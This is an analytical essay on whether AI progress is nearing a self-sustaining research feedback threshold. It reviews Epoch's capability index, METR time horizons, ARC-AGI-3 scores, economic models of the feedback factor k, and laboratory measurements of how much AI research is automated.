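The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. The pace has been roughly steady since the 2024 speed-up. A later Epoch analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was equivalent to about 16 points a year.

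This is a change in growth rate, without an obvious jump in level. The index could hardly show a jump by AI Impacts' definition, because the jump would have to equal ten years of progress. At the current pace, that is 150 points, more than three times the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

Steady growth in resources could produce the current pace without any threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies a gain of about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year hardware per dollar improves 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by roughly ten a year, which would add about 15 points to the index. The match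 with the current pace may be partly luck, since every figure is rough. Resources also grew quickly before 2024, but the index rose only half as fast then.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On these figures, the horizon doubled every five or six months until February 2025 and about every three months after that. In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

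Small improvements in reliability can produce much longer horizons. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes this assumption from the philosopher Toby Ord. If the model gets through each minute without a fatal mistake 99% of the time, its 50% horizon is 69 minutes. At 99.9%, the horizon is eleven and a half hours. As with a machine that needs all its parts, a model can go from failing almost all long tasks to completing most of them while its per-minute reliability rises by less than one percentage point.

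Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This can't explain the faster doubling since February 2025, because the best models had already passed that range by then. If anything, it makes earlier progress look faster than it was.

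In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who followed only coding and mathematics would have missed this gap.

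### Was the 2024 change within one paradigm?

Progress sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Epoch dates the change some months earlier, but an estimate fitted to scattered scores could easily be off by that much.

Reasoning models kept the basic architecture of earlier language models and still produced one token at a time. Developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models use more computing power while answering.

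The 2024 change happened within the paradigm if the paradigm is "large neural networks that generate text", but outside it if the paradigm is "train larger models to predict text". The narrower description fits the argument from thresholds better, because that argument is about what more of the same can do, and developers changed the training method. The new method had a visible precursor, since people had already found that models solved more problems when asked to work step by step. The 2024 change therefore shows that a new training method can change a trend, but it is weak evidence that scale alone can.

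### From 0.5% to 63% in six months

Scores on a much narrower measure, ARC-AGI-3, have risen faster. The test is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its earlier report on Opus 5.

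The rise looks steadier in terms of odds, a common scale for scores that can't go below 0 or above 100%. The odds went from about 1 to 200 in March to 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, growing about threefold a month in both periods. Someone who extended the line through the first two scores would have predicted about 66% for September, close to the actual result, but no one could have done this in March, when there was only one score. Three scores can't establish a curve, but these fit a steep, smooth rise at least as well as a jump.

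Results on older tests gave little warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses static puzzles, but its preview version scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete some 12-hour programming tasks but failed almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games. The best precedent was probably the first ARC-AGI test, on which AI systems had also started with very low scores. Together with the steady rise in Epoch's index, this was a good reason to expect ARC-AGI-3 scores to rise, but it wasn't enough to predict when.

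The score began near zero and rose steeply, so two of the five conditions for a threshold without visible precursors clearly held. But people who design new AI tests usually choose problems that current models can't solve, so a starting score near zero partly reflects their choice. The fifth condition, that nobody is working towards the outcome, is doubtful for any well-known public test.

The score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. A poor setup, like a poor prompt, can therefore hide much of a model's ability.

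### AI research as a self-feeding process

The most commonly proposed threshold is the point where AI speeds up AI research enough to sustain its own acceleration. In 2013, Yudkowsky described this with a multiplication factor, k, which is the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes. Economists have recently tried to estimate such a factor.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put this return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, for which they use 6.5 index points per unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third is how much each additional index point increases research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

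They therefore calculate how much a one-point increase in score would have to raise research productivity for k to reach 1, which is 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, progress could keep accelerating even without more researchers or computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain in model capability raises productivity by 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, compounded, which makes k roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration,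 though it seems to be strengthening.

Feedback can make a large difference even when k is below 1. If other inputs grow steadily and k stays constant, progress in the model eventually runs 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would without feedback, or 2.5 times as fast at k = 0.6. A lasting doubling of the pace requires a k of only 0.5, so a doubling doesn't show that AI has reached the threshold.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give a k of only about 0.3. But 9% is an average over the whole period. If the fourfold gain came almost entirely in the last nine points (about seven months at the current pace), the recent return would already be above the threshold.

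In their model, automating AI research might not set off an intelligence explosion, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause one. Progress in the model can also speed up and then stall. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI helps to improve only one. Making that stage ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no further improvement to it can raise the overall gain above 2 times.

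### A condition with two parts

Tadepalli asks what would happen if AI continued to take over research tasks while the numbers of researchers and computer chips stayed fixed. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Sustained acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed-up. If AI does 90 of 100 equally necessary tasks, that limit is tenfold, as in the earlier example. Tadepalli's baseline raises it to about 370-fold by letting plentiful results from some tasks partly make up for scarce results from others. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the same chips have to be divided among them, so the total supply of research labour stops growing.

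He calculates a return for each part, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the work AI does per unit of computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, while research staff grows 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the next doubling requires.

No public record shows which research tasks AI can do, so he estimates capability from METR's horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and that research tasks become rarer with length in the same pattern as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After he removes the part of horizon growth that came from extra computing power, the return is 3.45.

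Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals extend below 1, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different input values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
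| Neither fast enough | 7% |

He says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of them. Knowing how fast it improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Acceleration occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

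This result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, because the feedback could be too weak now and strong enough later. They ask whether it was strong enough in the recent past, when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli asks where the process would end up if recent trends continued and AI took over nearly all of the research.

The model leaves out experimental compute, the computing power researchers need to test their ideas, which could be one of the largest obstacles to acceleration. This makes acceleration look easier than it may be. But the model can represent the possibility of AI becoming better than any human at choosing what to research only as an increase in efficiency, and it can't describe research done without people.

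### Would anyone notice the crossing?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar factor to ask what crossing the threshold would look like. His version is

k = χa/σ,

where a is how much a gain in capability could increase research productivity, χ is the share of that increase that survives testing and development to reach the next model, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 40%, half of this reaches the next model, and further research becomes 25% harder. Then k is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8.

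Just above the threshold of k = 1, extra gains compound, but at first so slowly that they look like ordinary progress. The time it takes to develop a new model also limits how fast they compound. If each cycle takes six months, an extra gain can double no faster than every 3.6 years at k = 1.1, or every six months at k = 2. More researchers and chips can speed up progress without changing k. AI could therefore progress quickly without having crossed the threshold, or at a moderate pace after crossing it.

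Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback. The baseline comes from expert surveys and puts AGI 24 years away. He chose the feedback strengths without direct evidence, so the resulting dates are not forecasts.

| Feedback | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Always below the threshold | 21.4 | 52.8 |
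| Slightly above it for a while | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Far above it for a while | 4.5 | 0.45 |

An observer can infer little from early progress about what follows. The first two scenarios reach AGI less than three years apart but superintelligence about 22 years apart. In every scenario with feedback, k eventually falls as research gets harder, unless a new idea opens up more room for improvement.

Slow recovery is a warning sign of some other thresholds, and in principle it should also appear near this one. The effect of a one-off gain would take longer to fade as k approached 1. But this signal is probably impossible to measure, because each company has only a few model generations to compare and changes its spending and methods between them.

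Genewein and colleagues discuss a more extreme possibility, in which the growth rate rises with the level of capability. If AI capability started at 1 and initially grew by 10% a year, and the growth rate rose in proportion to capability, capability would become infinite after ten years. They point out that frictions normally slow such growth long before that, producing an S-curve. For AI, these could include a shortage of good training data, diminishing returns, the far greater computing power that stronger models need, and the limits of the current paradigm. Some may be surmountable, for instance if models can learn from data they generate themselves. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows at what point frictions will slow AI progress, and the early part of an S-curve can look like the start of an explosion.

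Tadepalli cites an analysis of a 6,930-fold gain in AI training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. About 2,700-fold came from changes that help more in larger models, which leaves a gain of only 2.6-fold that doesn't depend on size. If most improvements work only when developers also scale up, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would find it much harder to sustain an acceleration.

### What the laboratories have measured

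Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automation. It divided its AI research and development into 378 types of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how much of it AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

This rise may be less sudden than it looks. Whether Claude leads a task is a yes-or-no rating, like whether a guinea pig has an extra toe. If Claude improved gradually at many similar tasks, a large share could pass the cut-off within a few months. Anthropic also used its own models for the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it didn't publish the task list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

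Even if AI instantly completed the 26% of the work it leads, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, short of double the pace, unless AI also helped people with the rest.

Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace, but METR has since examined newer data from inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index showed a 1.9-fold speedup (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

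This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is already important. It doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since a k of about 0.5 could produce the same lasting change. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public version omits most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors.

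The estimated speedup has risen over time. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives figures of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5, and 1.9 in METR's report. At least the last increase came from adding unreleased models to the same comparison, so the figures are not three successive speeds. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. A single step would be a small jump in level, whereas feedback should keep the growth rate higher afterwards.

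The unreleased models may also help explain why Epoch's public index has been steady while METR found an acceleration. In addition, the index follows the best model from any company, so one company can speed up without changing it much.

Measurements of real work suggest slower progress than benchmarks do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers a computer can check, while real research is messier. Using OpenAI's internal data, he finds that the length of real research tasks its models could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart. He thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

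Naam's evidence is more relevant to AI research than a benchmark, but the comparison covers only four months. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate. Naam says he uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't released the same level of detail. The two companies may be progressing differently.

If Naam is right, Tadepalli's capability estimate is too high, because it relies on METR's horizons. With his other central estimates, the capability return still stays above 1 as long as the horizon on real research doubles at least every 15 months or so, rather than every 131 days as he assumes. But slow progress on real work could also mean that AI is becoming less useful for research than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower their k.

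### Which precursors can people measure?

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities is AI speeding up AI research. (RAND says language models drafted most of the text, and its researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26% is about half that share, if the two definitions are comparable.

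| Possible precursor | Who can measure it | How reliable it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Anyone with access | Fairly good for broad trends, but misses unreleased models |
| Length of task AI can complete | METR, and laboratories on their own work | Good for short tasks that are easy to check, weak for long or open-ended ones |
| Share of research that AI leads | Laboratories | Based on Anthropic's own models' ratings, which outsiders can't check |
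| Speed-up in overall progress | Laboratories, or METR with their permission | METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times |
| Gain in research from one more index point | Laboratories, through controlled trials | Only a rough 9%, against a threshold of 15% |
| Efficiency of AI at a fixed level of performance | Laboratories, or outsiders using open models | Estimates run from 1.1 to 3.2 times a year |
| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Laboratories | No public figures |

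The fifth row is the closest equivalent to the ratio Fermi plotted, because theory gives its value at the threshold. A laboratory could estimate it by randomly assigning different models to teams and comparing their results. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

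The efficiency row could improve quickly if laboratories published how much computing power they use, which outsiders have had to estimate for models since 2024. The estimate of k also depends on how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than they assumed, the same progress represents a lower return, and k is further from 1 than it seems.

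Sarma and colleagues think laboratories are best placed to collect this information but may be reluctant to share it because of competition and possible regulation. Outsiders' inferences about automation from indirect signs would be much less reliable.

Even perfect records from one company might not be enough to reveal an approaching threshold. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose three companies each have a k of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. The combined factor is 1.1, although each company's records would show only 0.6.
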